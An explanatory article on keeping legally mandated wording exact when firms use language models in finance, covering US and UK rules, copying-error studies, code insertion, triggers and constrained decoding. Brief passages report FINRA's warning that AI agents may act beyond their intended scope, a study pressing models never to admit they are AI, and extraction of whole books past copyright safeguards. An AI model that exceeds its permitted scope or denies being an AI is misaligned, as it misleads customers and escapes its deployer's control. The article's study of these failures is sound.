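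A language model that sees an application and a refusal could easily write a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The reasons should therefore come from the system or person that made the decision, and the model should at most put them into a sentence.

A chatbot can also deny credit without the lender intending it. Suppose a customer mentions a past bankruptcy and asks whether to apply for a mortgage. If the lender evaluates this information and tells the customer it would not approve a mortgage because of the bankruptcy, the official interpretation treats that as a denied application. The lender must then give the customer a notice, even if the customer never filled in a form. An assistant that explains the application process and leaves the decision to the lending system avoids this.

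### What a model form protects

Lenders may design their own letters, but the sample forms offer a legal protection called a safe harbour. According to the CFPB, proper use of Forms C-1 to C-4 satisfies the requirement to give the notice and a statement of reasons. A lender that uses the forms properly does not have to argue about whether its wording is close enough.

The word "proper" limits the protection. A lender that ticks the wrong reason on an exactly reproduced form has not met the requirement. A lender must also add the reasons it commonly uses if the form's checklist lacks them. It can leave out optional passages, such as the one telling applicants whom to contact about a credit score, without losing the safe harbour.

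If a lender lets a model rephrase the fixed parts of a form, the resulting letter may still be lawful, but the lender has to show that it is. If the model produces thousands of different letters, the lender might have to defend each one separately.

### UK investments with no set warning

By contrast, the UK regulator, the FCA, states in *Risk warnings for mainstream investments* that it does not prescribe risk wording for mainstream investments, such as ordinary funds. Many firms had believed that they had to use the phrase "capital at risk". The FCA's behavioural tests suggest that the phrase is often ineffective on its own and that consumers often don't read it.

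The page also clarifies that promotions don't need a separate warning, risks don't have to come before benefits, and firms don't have to repeat a generic warning on every page. Promotions must still be fair, clear and not misleading, give a balanced impression of benefits and risks, and make it clear when a customer's capital is at risk. The FCA supports statements that explain, in context, the potential benefits and the risks of investing.

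A generative system is well suited to explaining the risks relevant to a customer's circumstances. If a customer asks about investing for a house deposit in two years, the model can explain that a fall in the market just before the purchase could leave too little for the deposit. Code that adds "capital at risk" to every reply would not make an unbalanced answer fair, though it would be easier to build. The FCA also cautions that generic warnings can distract from the relevant risks.

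The platform in London therefore has to classify the investment before writing about it. The model should answer a question about an index fund in its own words but use the fixed warning for a question about brewery shares. When a reply covers both, it is safest to insert the warning and make clear which investment it refers to.

### Legends and balance in US securities advertising

US securities rules also combine fixed text with free explanation. Under Rule 482 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), many mutual fund advertisements must tell investors to consider a fund's objectives, risks, charges and expenses, and to read the prospectus. If an advertisement quotes past performance, it must also explain that this doesn't guarantee future results and that the value of an investment will fluctuate. The industry calls these passages legends. Different funds' versions look much alike,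 but the rule lists the points to cover and leaves the phrasing to the firm. For money market funds, however, the rule supplies the wording of the main risk statement.

Brokerage firms must also follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and it has long banned most predictions of performance. In October 2026 the SEC approved an exception for projected performance and targeted returns. To use it, a firm must have policies to ensure that a projection suits its audience, must explain the assumptions, risks and limitations, and must keep records of the projection's source (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*).

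FINRA considered more specific disclosures and dropped them. According to Morgan Lewis' *Unfinished Business* (2026), a 2023 version would have required firms to disclose prominently that the projections were hypothetical and that nobody guaranteed the results. FINRA decided that the duty to explain the limitations already covered this. Almazora reports that FINRA later dropped two more disclosures, on whether figures are net of fees and on why actual results might differ.

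Even when their charts are similar, a futures adviser has to reproduce a set statement beside its simulated results, while a brokerage has to explain its projection clearly enough for its intended audience to understand. A firm in both businesses therefore can't use one disclaimer for everything.

The new exception also generally does not permit projections for a mass audience or the general retail public. FINRA wants them to go only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them. An assistant on an open website should therefore decline to project a return, even if it could explain the assumptions well.

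### Approving and recording AI-written messages

Under Rule 2210, a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a principal (a qualified supervisor at the firm) generally has to approve it before use. Messages to fewer people are correspondence, which the firm supervises but does not have to approve one by one. Firms must keep records of both and file some retail communications with FINRA, including many about mutual funds.

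Chatbot messages do not clearly belong to either class. According to freewritings.law's *Frequently Asked Questions for FINRA Member Firms on AI Use* (2024), FINRA says they may fall into the existing categories, including correspondence. Plainstamp's *FINRA Regulatory Notice 24-09 (AI in customer communications)*, a guide for software builders, adds that retail communications need a principal's approval even when AI wrote them. A reply composed for one customer looks like correspondence, while a stored paragraph that code inserts into thousands of replies looks like a retail communication. But a principal can approve that paragraph once, as a drug company can file a stock answer once.

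FINRA has not written a separate rulebook for AI. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes FINRA's rules as technology-neutral, with firms still responsible for compliance when they use generative tools. FINRA's latest annual report, from December 2026, concentrates on agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little human involvement. Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026) states that a quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents may act beyond their intended scope and compound errors they have invented.

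Its suggestions include narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. For mandated text, a useful log would record which version of the master text a customer received and which condition required it. A log of only the model's replies would not show why a notice is missing.

### Liability for wrong or misplaced wording

The CFTC cites two court cases as examples of unacceptable ways to present hypothetical results. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the prescribed statement appeared on a different page from the results. In *CFTC v. Heffernan* (2003), it was on a webpage but not in the advertisement that contained the results. A chatbot that quotes a simulated return and links to a page of disclaimers would repeat the second mistake.

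In both examples the agency objects to the statement's position, not its wording. The cases also concerned the anti-fraud section of the Commodity Exchange Act, and the CFTC's notice doesn't list any penalties. They show that a correct statement in the wrong place offers little protection, but not what the penalty would be for a small wording error alone.

Regulators also penalise weak procedures. In 2024 the SEC fined five investment advisers for advertising hypothetical performance without adopting the required policies on who should see it. A deployer could make the same mistake, even with accurate text, if it let an assistant show such figures to anyone who asked.

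Under Regulation B, a lender that has a third party send its refusal notice is not liable for the third party's violation if the lender supplied accurate information on time and maintained reasonable procedures to prevent errors. But the CFPB sets out this protection in its comments on applications submitted through a third party, such as a dealer that passes one application to several lenders. A lender that rents a model to write its own refusal letters should not assume that the software vendor counts as such a third party.

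## What happens when a model is asked to recite the text

A futures adviser that must show the 104-word US statement beside its simulated results could paste the statement into the model's instructions and add "repeat this exactly", which takes minutes. The model can still miscopy the statement, recall an outdated version or leave it out. A quick trial may well miss these errors, and the adviser needs the right words in every reply that quotes a result.

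### Copying strings that repeat

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested the simplest form of copying on five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. They gave each model a sequence, told it to output that sequence and nothing else, and accepted only exact copies.

One task used strings made from only two symbols, such as 0 and 1. For some strings, the researchers started with one symbol and repeatedly placed a random symbol between two copies of the string so far, so that long stretches recur with small differences. In the other strings, about 95% of the symbols were "a" and the rest were "b". The strings were 128 to 4,095 symbols long and were grouped into five length bands, with 50 strings per band.

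The other task was closer to office work. The models received sensor readings separated by commas and had to return them as a Python list, which is the same numbers inside square brackets. There were 50 lists at each of four lengths: 200, 300, 400 and 500 readings. The readings repeated a pattern of two to ten values, as measurements of a swinging pendulum might.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, although every input was far shorter than the models' limits. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. Another experiment isolated the effect of repetition in three of the models. The researchers repeated a block of four to ten symbols until the string had 1,000 symbols, then flipped some of them at random. When they flipped fewer symbols, more exact repeats remained and the models copied the string correctly less often.

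Wen and colleagues explain this by comparing two ways a model could copy text. It could count, looking up the 57th symbol of the source to write the 57th symbol of the copy. Or it could match, finding the last few symbols it has written in the source and writing whatever comes next there. Researchers call the network components that match in this way "induction heads". Matching fails when the same run of symbols occurs in several places with different continuations.

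The researchers conjecture that language models combine counting, which is unreliable at unfamiliar lengths, with matching, which repetition disrupts. They found signs of both in a small model they had trained. They did not look inside the five commercial models, so for those they inferred the explanation only from the pattern of errors.

Legal text also repeats itself, but less. In the US statement, "these results" occurs three times, followed by "are", "do" and "may", so a model that matched only those two words would have three candidates for the next word. A few more words of context identify the right one, which is why a short legal paragraph is much easier to copy than a long string of zeros and ones.

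### Why counting is hard for a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built in layers. In each layer, every token draws information from the tokens before it. Most of these models represent position by the distance between two tokens. In a copying task, the distance from a symbol to its copy is the length of the string plus the length of the separator between the string and its copy. With a three-token separator, the distance is six for a string of three symbols and eight for a string of five, so no single distance works for strings of every length.

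Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer whose position system depends only on distance can't copy every string of up to five symbols made from a two-symbol alphabet. Commercial models have many layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The researchers also prove that two layers can be enough, at least up to a certain length. This suggests that the failures come from what models learn in training and not from a hard limit of the design. However, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that the researchers trained specifically on copying still made errors.

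Their remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column, and starts a new row at every line break. If the source and the copy are on separate lines, each copied symbol is a fixed number of columns from the original, whatever the length of the string. The researchers trained models with up to 1.4 billion weights with it. On strings much longer than those it had practised copying, the largest model got 92% right in one test, while the same model with the standard system got none right. A deployer can't simply switch 2D-RoPE on in a rented model, because the researchers built it in from the start of training.

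The study gives no error rate for ordinary mandated text. The researchers chose strings that repeat, and the shortest had about as many tokens as the whole US statement. They also switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in three of the five models.

### Copying ordinary prose

Zhang and colleagues used more realistic material, and again counted only exact copies as correct.

| Text to copy | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
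|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 33% | 42% | 56% |
| Passages from scientific articles | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| Program code | 66% | 91% | 97% |
| Random key strings | 81% | 78% | 99% |

The poor contract results came from a task that required the model to find the right clauses in a stretch of contract and put them into a data format, as well as copy them. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Ministral-8B, on 658 examples, its score rose from 19% to 99%. A model that could not copy would be unlikely to learn so fast, so most of the errors were probably about format and where clauses begin and end.

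An adviser who pastes in one clearly marked statement gives the model an easier task, closer to copying the random keys. DeepSeek-V4-Pro miscopied two of those 250 keys. That is a good result for a language model, but at that rate, 8,000 of every million statements the adviser sent would be faulty.

Some errors occurred in the middle of a passage. One model changed "IPv" to "Ipv" inside a long key but copied the characters around it correctly. In other cases the model stopped in the wrong place. When asked for a complete laboratory procedure, it stopped after the first sentence, apparently because it took the full stop for the end of the passage. Models also continued past the end of the passage. In the adviser's case, a client might receive only the statement's first sentence, or the whole statement followed by the next line of the developer's instructions.

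The wording of the request also affects how often a model copies text exactly. Qwen3-8B reproduced 77% of scientific passages exactly with the original instruction, 56% with one paraphrase of it, and 78% with another. A developer who rewords a prompt can therefore change the error rate even if the mandated text stays the same.

### Text that goes through many edits

A model may also have to preserve mandated text while it works on something else. Suppose a lender asks an assistant to revise a refusal letter twenty times. If the model writes out the whole letter each time, it also rewrites the mandated notice, which nobody asked it to change.

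Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much models damage documents by having them make an edit and then undo it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense and then merges the files, which should restore the original. After ten such pairs of edits, the three best of 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average. Losses were greater in longer documents. GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% of those of about 10,000.

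These edits were much harder than most changes to a letter. The scoring was less strict than an exact comparison because it went by meaning, so 200 grams and 0.2 kilograms counted as the same. In the strongest models, most of the loss came from altered rather than missing content, so a reviewer who only checked that every paragraph was still there would overlook it.

Newer models will probably do better. In the same test, the score after twenty interactions rose from 15% for GPT-4o to 72% for GPT 5.4, which came only 16 months later. But the lender can't tell from a higher average whether the notice in a particular letter is intact.

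### Instructions that conflict

Some of the deployer's other instructions in the prompt may conflict with the mandated text. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes an accidental example in IFEval, a widely used test of how well models follow instructions. One item required the model to repeat a sentence verbatim, including its commas, and also to avoid commas.

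A deployer can easily make the same mistake. If the prompt limits replies to 80 words, the 104-word statement can't fit, and the model must break one of the two instructions. "Use plain English" and "avoid legal jargon" conflict less obviously, but both can lead a model to reword the statement. The prompt should exempt the mandated text from every rule on style and length, though this makes an exact copy more likely without guaranteeing it.

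Published instruction-following scores can also hide errors. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced IFEval, reports a strict score and a loose one. The loose score also accepts replies that pass only after software deletes their first or last line. If a model is told to end with an exact phrase, its reply can still pass the loose check with "Hope it helps." on a new line after the phrase, so the strict score is the relevant one for a deployer.

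### How small error rates add up

At about 1.25 tokens per word, the US statement is 130 tokens long. If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time, the chance that it gets all 130 right is 0.9999¹³⁰, or about 98.7%. In a million replies, about 13,000 would contain an error.

| Accuracy per token | Exact copies of a 130-token statement | Faulty copies per million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 87.8% | about 122,000 |
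| 99.99% | 98.7% | about 13,000 |
| 99.999% | 99.87% | about 1,300 |
| 99.9999% | 99.987% | about 130 |

To get down to one faulty copy in a million, the model could make only one error in 130 million tokens.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every token in every reply is equally likely to be right. Real errors cluster, and the effect on the total depends on how they cluster. If all the risk lay in one difficult word, that word would be wrong 1.3% of the time and the total would still be about 13,000.

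The number of faulty replies falls if errors are concentrated in the same replies. A model that skips a sentence gets dozens of tokens wrong at once. If each faulty reply had 13 wrong tokens, an average accuracy of 99.99% would mean only 1,000 faulty replies per million. Laban and colleagues found similar clustering in their editing test, where about 80% of the total loss came from occasional rounds in which a document lost at least a tenth of its score.

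Errors can also cluster in particular situations, such as long conversations or requests in another language. A trial that uses only short English questions might find no errors while clients who write in Spanish receive faulty statements every day.

### Reciting from memory

A developer might save space by telling the model to add "the CFTC's statement on hypothetical results" without supplying the text. The model then has to rely on its training and may accurately recite a version that is no longer in force.

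The current wording took effect on 26 March 2007, but the law website ChanRobles still shows the CFTC rule with the previous wording, with no warning that it is out of date. The old statement has 92 words, and 85 of them appear in the same order in the current one. In its notice, the CFTC mentions only one change to the wording, the order of "hypothetical" and "simulated", but there are others. For example, "since the trades" became "because these trades", and "those shown" became "these being shown".

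The odd "these" in the current statement therefore dates from the 2007 version, so a model that writes "those" may be recalling the old text rather than correcting the grammar.

The overlap also makes it easy for a model to mix the versions. After their different openings, the two texts have seven points where the same words are followed by a different next word, and a model could switch versions at any of them. After "been executed", for instance, the old text has "the results" and the current one has "these results".

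Telling the model to use the current version helps only if it has learned which one that is, and a page like the one on ChanRobles doesn't show which version is current. A model also can't recall changes that a regulator made after the model was trained. Supplying the text in the prompt solves both problems.

### Leaving the text out

Researchers have studied omission mostly through medical disclaimers with no required wording. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put each of 500 patient questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted answers that explicitly disclosed the model's limits, with phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and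 0.97% for 2025.

The starting point is weak because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model's rate also varied by topic, from 80.7% of answers about mental health to 0.3% of answers about medicines and their interactions. The study reports a similar fall for questions about medical images, to 1.05% in 2025, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the study's own figures of 26% to 69% for one of the four models from that year.

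How a study defines a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted it and found a disclaimer or a referral in 99% of responses. A compliance team must also decide what to count, and under an exact-wording rule only the prescribed text counts.

Other studies found that the rate depends on the type of question and the model:

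- In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which asked about back pain, 82.8% of answers to text questions had a disclaimer but only 28% of answers about images did. Some leading chatbots dropped to zero on the images.
- On children's hip X-rays, *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's responses and 60.0% of Claude's.
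- *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that warnings varied by chatbot and by date, apparently because vendors had changed their systems and not because the complaints differed.

Sharma and colleagues didn't instruct the models to add a disclaimer, so their figures show what models do by default. An explicit instruction should make disclaimers more common, but these studies don't establish by how much. A deployer should test the instruction on every kind of question it expects, and again whenever the vendor updates the model.

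Customers may also ask the model to leave the text out. A client who has seen the statement five times might write "just the numbers, please". The CFTC's rule makes no exception for such requests, but a model trained to be helpful may do as the client asks. No published test of this exact situation appears to exist. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) sets up a similar conflict over whether a model discloses that it is an AI. Its instructions range from a plain "You are a helpful assistant" to a role as a 20-year-old woman called Jane who must never say she is AI, and each comes in five wordings. The adviser could test its own assistant in the same way, using requests from a neutral question to a direct order to drop the statement.

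### Filters against verbatim reproduction

Some safeguards are meant to stop models from reproducing text word for word, mainly because of copyright. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that one commercial model could produce entire books almost verbatim, while another eventually refused to continue. A safeguard that blocks long verbatim passages could also block a legal notice, because the words alone don't show that a law requires them.

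Anchored Decoding, which Jacqueline He presented in 2026, is one such method that can change wording without a refusal. It pairs the main model with a "safe" model trained only on permissively licensed text. At each step, it limits how far the main model's output may depart from what the safe model would produce, and the user sets the total allowance. Reproducing a passage that only the main model has memorised uses up this allowance, so the output shifts towards different words. The method removed up to 75% of the measurable difference in copying between the two models.

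A statement in the prompt would probably still be reproduced word for word, since the safe model could read it there too. A statement recalled from training is more at risk, unless the safe model has also learned it. Nobody seems to have published a case of a filter blocking a legal notice, but a deployer can check by requesting each of its mandated texts with the vendor's safeguards switched on. The check should cover the whole reply, because a filter that stops the output partway through could leave a client with the simulated profit and only half of the statement.

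## Inserting the text by code

Ordinary software can store the 104-word US statement in a database and copy it into the reply. Because the language model never writes the statement, it can't skip a sentence or change "these" to "those". The code may still show the wrong text, put it in the wrong place or fail to show it at all.

### How the reply comes together

1. A store holds the master texts, each with its version and dates.
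2. A trigger decides whether a mandated text is due in this reply and, if so, which one.
3. The model drafts the rest of the reply. Either the draft contains a marker, a short code such as {HYPO_STATEMENT}, or the page has an empty field reserved for the text.
4. A renderer, the program that turns the draft into what the customer sees, fetches the master text and puts it where the marker or field is.

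Nothing that can rewrite text should run after the last step. Rasa's *Contextual Response Rephraser* describes an optional component of the company's chatbot software that does this, using a language model to reword replies that developers wrote in advance so that they suit the conversation. By default, the component leaves a developer's own replies unchanged, but one setting applies it to every reply the developer hasn't exempted. A developer who turns this on to get friendlier greetings would also send the legal notices through the model unless they were exempted. Rasa warns that the model sometimes alters the meaning.

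Rasa's *Assistant Tone* recommends fixed variants where a firm needs strict control over wording, but it also suggests running them through the rephraser for a final polish, which would undo that control. Its sample tests score a reworded reply for relevance and factual grounding, with a pass mark of 0.90. Neither test checks that the wording is identical, so the brewery chatbot's softened warning might pass both.

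### A fixed frame, a marker or a full script

The simplest design keeps the text in a frame that is always on the screen. The UK rules require this for the brewery's warning, and the FCA extends the duty to every linked page about the investment. The model has no control over the frame, so it can't leave the warning out. But a frame suits a page about one product better than a chat about several, because code has to change the text when a customer moves from brewery shares to a cryptoasset, which has a different warning. The UK's personalised warning needs a pop-up box in the middle of the screen instead of a frame.

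With a marker, the text can appear beside the sentence it qualifies, but the model has to write the marker and may misspell it, leave it out or put it too late in the reply. One short code is much easier to copy than 104 words, and the renderer can catch a misspelled marker because it matches nothing in the store. A missing marker is harder to detect, so the system needs a separate trigger to establish that the text was due. It can then add the text or withhold the reply.

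Similar fields can fill blanks inside a master text, such as the customer's name in the personalised warning. Parlant's *Canned Responses*, the documentation for a toolkit for building customer-service chatbots, describes a field that the language model fills in from context. Using such a field here would let the model write part of the mandated text. Parlant's standard name field avoids this but shows "Guest" for anyone who hasn't registered. A firm using it could address the warning to "Guest", although the FCA requires the firm to obtain the client's full name first.

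A fully scripted reply contains no generated words. The model works out what the customer wants, and the system replies with stored text. In Parlant's strict mode, the model drafts a reply that the customer never sees, the software finds stored replies that resemble the draft and fills in their fields, and the model picks the best match. If nothing fits, the customer gets a message written for that situation. A developer can limit strict mode to certain conditions, so that an assistant answers questions about returns from stored text but chats freely about opening hours. Parlant assistants also often send short generated acknowledgements such as "Got it.", so a developer who wants no generated words has to supply stored acknowledgements too.

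*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a Rasa design that gives the model a smaller task, translating each message into short commands. For "I want to transfer $55 to John", the model outputs one command that starts a transfer and two that set the recipient and the amount. Code then follows the steps that the developer wrote and sends stored replies. The commands can't directly change those steps, so a customer can't get the model to skip one.

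The researchers built one banking assistant this way and another with an older method, which assigns each message to one of a fixed list of intents. In 71 test conversations, the new version passed 68 and the old one 34. The developers had used the same tests to guide their work, so real customers would probably cause more failures. A conversation can fail even if every reply is worded correctly, because the system may send replies at the wrong moment.

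### Deciding when the text is due

Inserting the text by code prevents wording errors, but it doesn't prevent omissions when the trigger misses a case. Suppose a mandated text is due in 100,000 replies and the trigger detects 99% of them. Then 99,000 customers receive the exact wording and 1,000 receive a reply without it. If a model had written the 130-token US statement instead, with 99.99% accuracy per token, about 1,300 of the 99,000 copies would also have contained an error.

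| Trigger | Typical cause of a miss | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on display | A fault in the page | Many people see text that doesn't concern them |
| Rule on account or product data | The conversation moves to something the data doesn't cover | Someone has to keep the rules up to date |
| Classifier | Unusual phrasing | False alarms |
| The model's own decision | The model overlooks its instruction | The failure rate is hard to predict |

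An always-on display works best when an assistant covers a single product. On a platform that sells both high-risk investments and index funds, it would show the high-risk warning even above an explanation of an index fund.

A rule uses facts the system already holds, such as which product page the customer is on or whether code has just run a simulation. It gives the same answer every time, and a lawyer can read it. Rules also work well for choosing between variants. For example, the NFA's statement on hypothetical results has extra wording for firms with little or no experience of trading actual accounts, and a firm can record its experience in a database once. But a customer on the savings page may ask about brewery shares, and a rule based only on the page won't detect that.

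A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here "due" and "not due". It can detect a mention of the brewery shares anywhere in the draft reply. It gives each draft a score, and the deployer decides how high the score must be for the text to appear. Suppose 100,000 of a million replies are due the text, and the deployer lowers the threshold so that the classifier catches 99.9% of them. The misses fall from 1,000 to 100. If false alarms rise from 1% to 5% of the other 900,000 replies, 45,000 customers see a notice they didn't need, up from 9,000. For most notices the lower threshold is better, provided the extra text isn't false for the customers who see it.

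Letting the model decide when to insert the text is the riskiest choice. Parlant's *Message Generation* gives the example of a model that is instructed always to mention a 30-day return policy when discussing returns, but leaves it out when telling a customer how to return a shirt. Parlant has the model restate each instruction, and say how it will follow it, immediately before writing the reply. In the company's own tests, this raised the success rate from 81.5% to 90.2%, compared with 86.1% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. If a model produced its marker at those rates, between 9,800 and 18,500 of the 100,000 replies that require the text would lack it. The tests weren't about legal notices, and a strong model with one clear instruction may do much better, but the system should not rely on the model alone to trigger the insertion.

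A deployer can show the text whenever any one of several triggers fires. If a rule and a classifier each independently missed 1% of the 100,000 cases that require the text, only 10 cases would get past both. But an oddly worded request about an unlisted product may get past both, so the real number is likely to be higher.

### What the store has to record

An entry for the UK warning on unlisted shares might look like this:

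| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | UK-SHARES-FULL |
| Jurisdiction | United Kingdom |
| Language | English |
| Channel | Website and app |
| Version | 2 |
| Dates in force | From 8 October 2025, no end date yet |
| Approver | Head of compliance, with the date of approval |
| Checksum | A short code computed from the text |

The channel field distinguishes this warning from its short form. A Welsh translation would need its own entry and its own approver.

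A checksum is a short value computed from the text, and changing even a comma almost certainly changes it. The renderer can therefore recompute the checksum before each use and block a text that someone has edited by accident. A matching checksum doesn't show that the text was correct when someone first entered it.

The store should keep old versions, since a firm may have to show which wording was in force when a customer complained. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, keeps old versions of its own rules. Its *Appendix A to Part 1002* (2022), an earlier list of agency addresses, gives the date its amendments took effect and is marked as no longer current.

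### The 2023 change of agency addresses

That list supplies the agency name and address that a US lender must include in a credit refusal notice. In March 2023, CFPB (2023) revised the details of ten agencies, including its own. The bureau had printed the wrong ZIP code for itself when it republished the rules it took over in July 2011. A large bank that copied the official list exactly would have given refused applicants the wrong ZIP code for more than a decade.

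The new list took effect on 19 April 2023, but lenders didn't have to use it until 20 March 2024. The CFPB allowed the extra time so that firms could make the change during regular system updates, but encouraged them to correct their forms sooner. A store with a single "valid from" date can't represent the eleven months in which a lender could use either version. It needs both the date from which the firm may use the new text and the last date on which it may use the old one.

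The new list had mistakes too. On 25 August 2023, CFPB's *Agency Contact Information; Technical Corrections* (2023) corrected four clerical errors in the March rule:

- In the list for credit refusals, the National Credit Union Administration's address included a division that didn't belong there.
- A separate summary of consumers' rights gave a telephone number as 1-800-XXX-XXXX.
- The same summary dropped the word "Consumer" from the name of an aviation office.
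- A web address for tables of interest rates was wrong.

Docutech's *Document Updates* (2023) announced that the supplier had put the new addresses into two numbered forms, including a statement of credit denial, which would go live on 12 July 2023. The CFPB's correction came six weeks later, so a firm that updated promptly might have had to update again. A central store like Docutech's spares each lender from editing its own letters, but it also spreads any mistake in the official source to all of them.

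The correction left at least one mistake. CFPB's *Appendix A to Part 1002*, the list now in force, still refers to the "United States Small Business Association", although the agency is the Small Business Administration. Code that inserts the entry unchanged will reproduce the error. The notice only has to be substantially similar to the official wording, so a lender's lawyers could reasonably correct the name and record the reason. They would have less freedom to do this under a rule that required exact wording.

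Kudlacek's *Regulator Name & Address on Adverse Action Notices* reported in April 2026, two years after the deadline, that reviewers at a bank-compliance consultancy still find institutions that haven't updated the addresses, but it didn't give a number. The likely cause is an old template, which reproduces an outdated address as reliably as a current one. The software should therefore block any text past its end date and alert whoever is responsible for it several weeks before that date.

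### Approved modules in drug marketing

Some companies build whole promotions from reusable text. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a talk by Virginia Foley, chief executive of Compliance Forward. Foley uses what she calls atomic content, self-contained messages that a company can assemble into compliant emails, social media posts and television advertisements. She does this because the number of promotions keeps growing and regulatory budgets do not. She gives no figures on errors or time saved.

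Approved modules also keep FDA filings manageable, but approving them separately doesn't guarantee fair balance between benefits and risks. A reply with five benefit modules and one short risk module could break the fair balance rule even though the company approved all six. It is safer to tie each benefit module to the risk information it needs, so that code always inserts them together.

### Repetition, stiffness and poor fit

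People stop noticing text that they see everywhere. Waystone's *The FCA’s new financial promotions regime for high-risk investments* reports that, in the FCA's research, the phrase "capital at risk" came across as "wallpaper". Users may well stop noticing a 104-word statement that appears five times in one conversation.

Stock wording can also sound stiff. In late 2025, The Wisdom Council (2026) showed 1,010 UK savers and investors the text "Capital at risk. Past performance does not guarantee future returns." When asked to pick words that described it, 23% chose "legalistic" and 14% chose "box ticking". For three plainer alternatives, 15% to 17% chose "legalistic", and the share choosing "box ticking" was little or no lower. The wording made a larger difference to what people understood, as 38% thought the stock text meant they might lose everything, compared with 21% to 25% for the alternatives.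 A firm can act on this finding for ordinary funds, where UK rules leave the wording open, but not where the regulator has fixed the words.

Formulaic writing doesn't always put readers off. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that one short template matched 88.0% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies to people seeking empathy, compared with 61.0% of human replies. As the title indicates, people liked the model's replies. But the wording of those replies varied, so the finding may not apply to mandated text, which is identical every time.

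A fixed text may also fit badly with the conversation around it. A client who has just written about losing her savings might get two kind sentences followed by the required paragraph on simulated trading. In a fully scripted system, a client who asks an unforeseen question may get only an apology.

Better placement can ease some of these problems. If the text has its own bordered box, readers can recognise it as a standing notice, and the model's sentences don't have to lead into it. The developer can tell the model that the notice will appear, so it doesn't add its own version. If an assistant gathers five simulated results into one compact table, it needs one statement beside the table instead of five. The statement stays the same length, though, and a firm can use only the positions the rule allows.

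### A trading adviser's chatbot

Suppose a client of a US futures adviser asks the firm's chatbot how its current strategy would have done in 2020. The model turns the question into a request to a simulation program, which returns a gain of 18% and labels it hypothetical. That label triggers code that fetches the prescribed statement, so the system doesn't have to interpret the client's phrasing. The code fetches either the CFTC's statement or the NFA's, depending on which the firm has adopted.

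The model writes a short explanation with a marker in place of the figure. The renderer replaces the marker with a card that contains both the 18% figure and the statement. Because the card is a single unit, the chat can't display the figure without the statement. If the model omits the marker, the code puts the card at the end of the reply.

A frame at the top of the chat window would be a weaker choice here because the CFTC requires the statement to be in immediate proximity to the results. A figure near the bottom of the window could be a full screen away from the frame. The layout the UK requires for brewery shares may therefore fail the US rule.

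The client then asks what the gain would have meant for an investment of $50,000. The model can work out $9,000 from the conversation without running a simulation, so there is no label to trigger the statement. The adviser can instruct the model to send all such calculations to the simulation program, but it may not always do so. Code should therefore also search each draft for numbers outside a card, and a classifier can help catch phrases such as "nearly a fifth", which contain no digits. If either finds a hypothetical result, the system discards the draft and sends one stored sentence and the card instead.

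Suppose 100,000 of the chatbot's replies contain hypothetical results, and 97,000 of those results come from the simulation program with their labels attached. If the checks on the draft catch 90% of the other 3,000, 300 clients see a result without the statement. A classifier that worked alone and caught 99% of the 100,000 would miss 1,000.

The figure and the statement must also stay together outside the chat. According to *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*, an unofficial copy of the rules, the requirement covers information sent by e-mail, so a transcript e-mailed to a client must include the whole card. A phone notification that previews the reply as "up 18%" would show the result alone, so the preview should say only that a reply is ready.

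## Forcing the text during generation

Constrained decoding lets the model write the mandated text but blocks every wrong token before the software picks the next one. Forcing a single fixed sentence this way gives the same result as pasting it in with code. The method is more useful when the model has to make a choice, such as which approved reason matches a loan officer's note about a refused application.

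### Grammars and masks

The developer first writes a grammar, a set of formal rules that defines which outputs are acceptable. A grammar can be as loose as "any valid JSON", a common format that stores data in named fields, or as strict as "one of these two words". At each step, a program called a checker takes the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to an acceptable output. The resulting list of allowed and blocked tokens is the mask. The software sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1 again:

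q(i) = p(i) / α if the mask allows token i, and q(i) = 0 if it doesn't

Here p(i) is the model's probability for the token before masking, and α is the total probability of all allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues call α the feasible mass in *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). If the mask allows only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, α is 0.25 and the new probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20.

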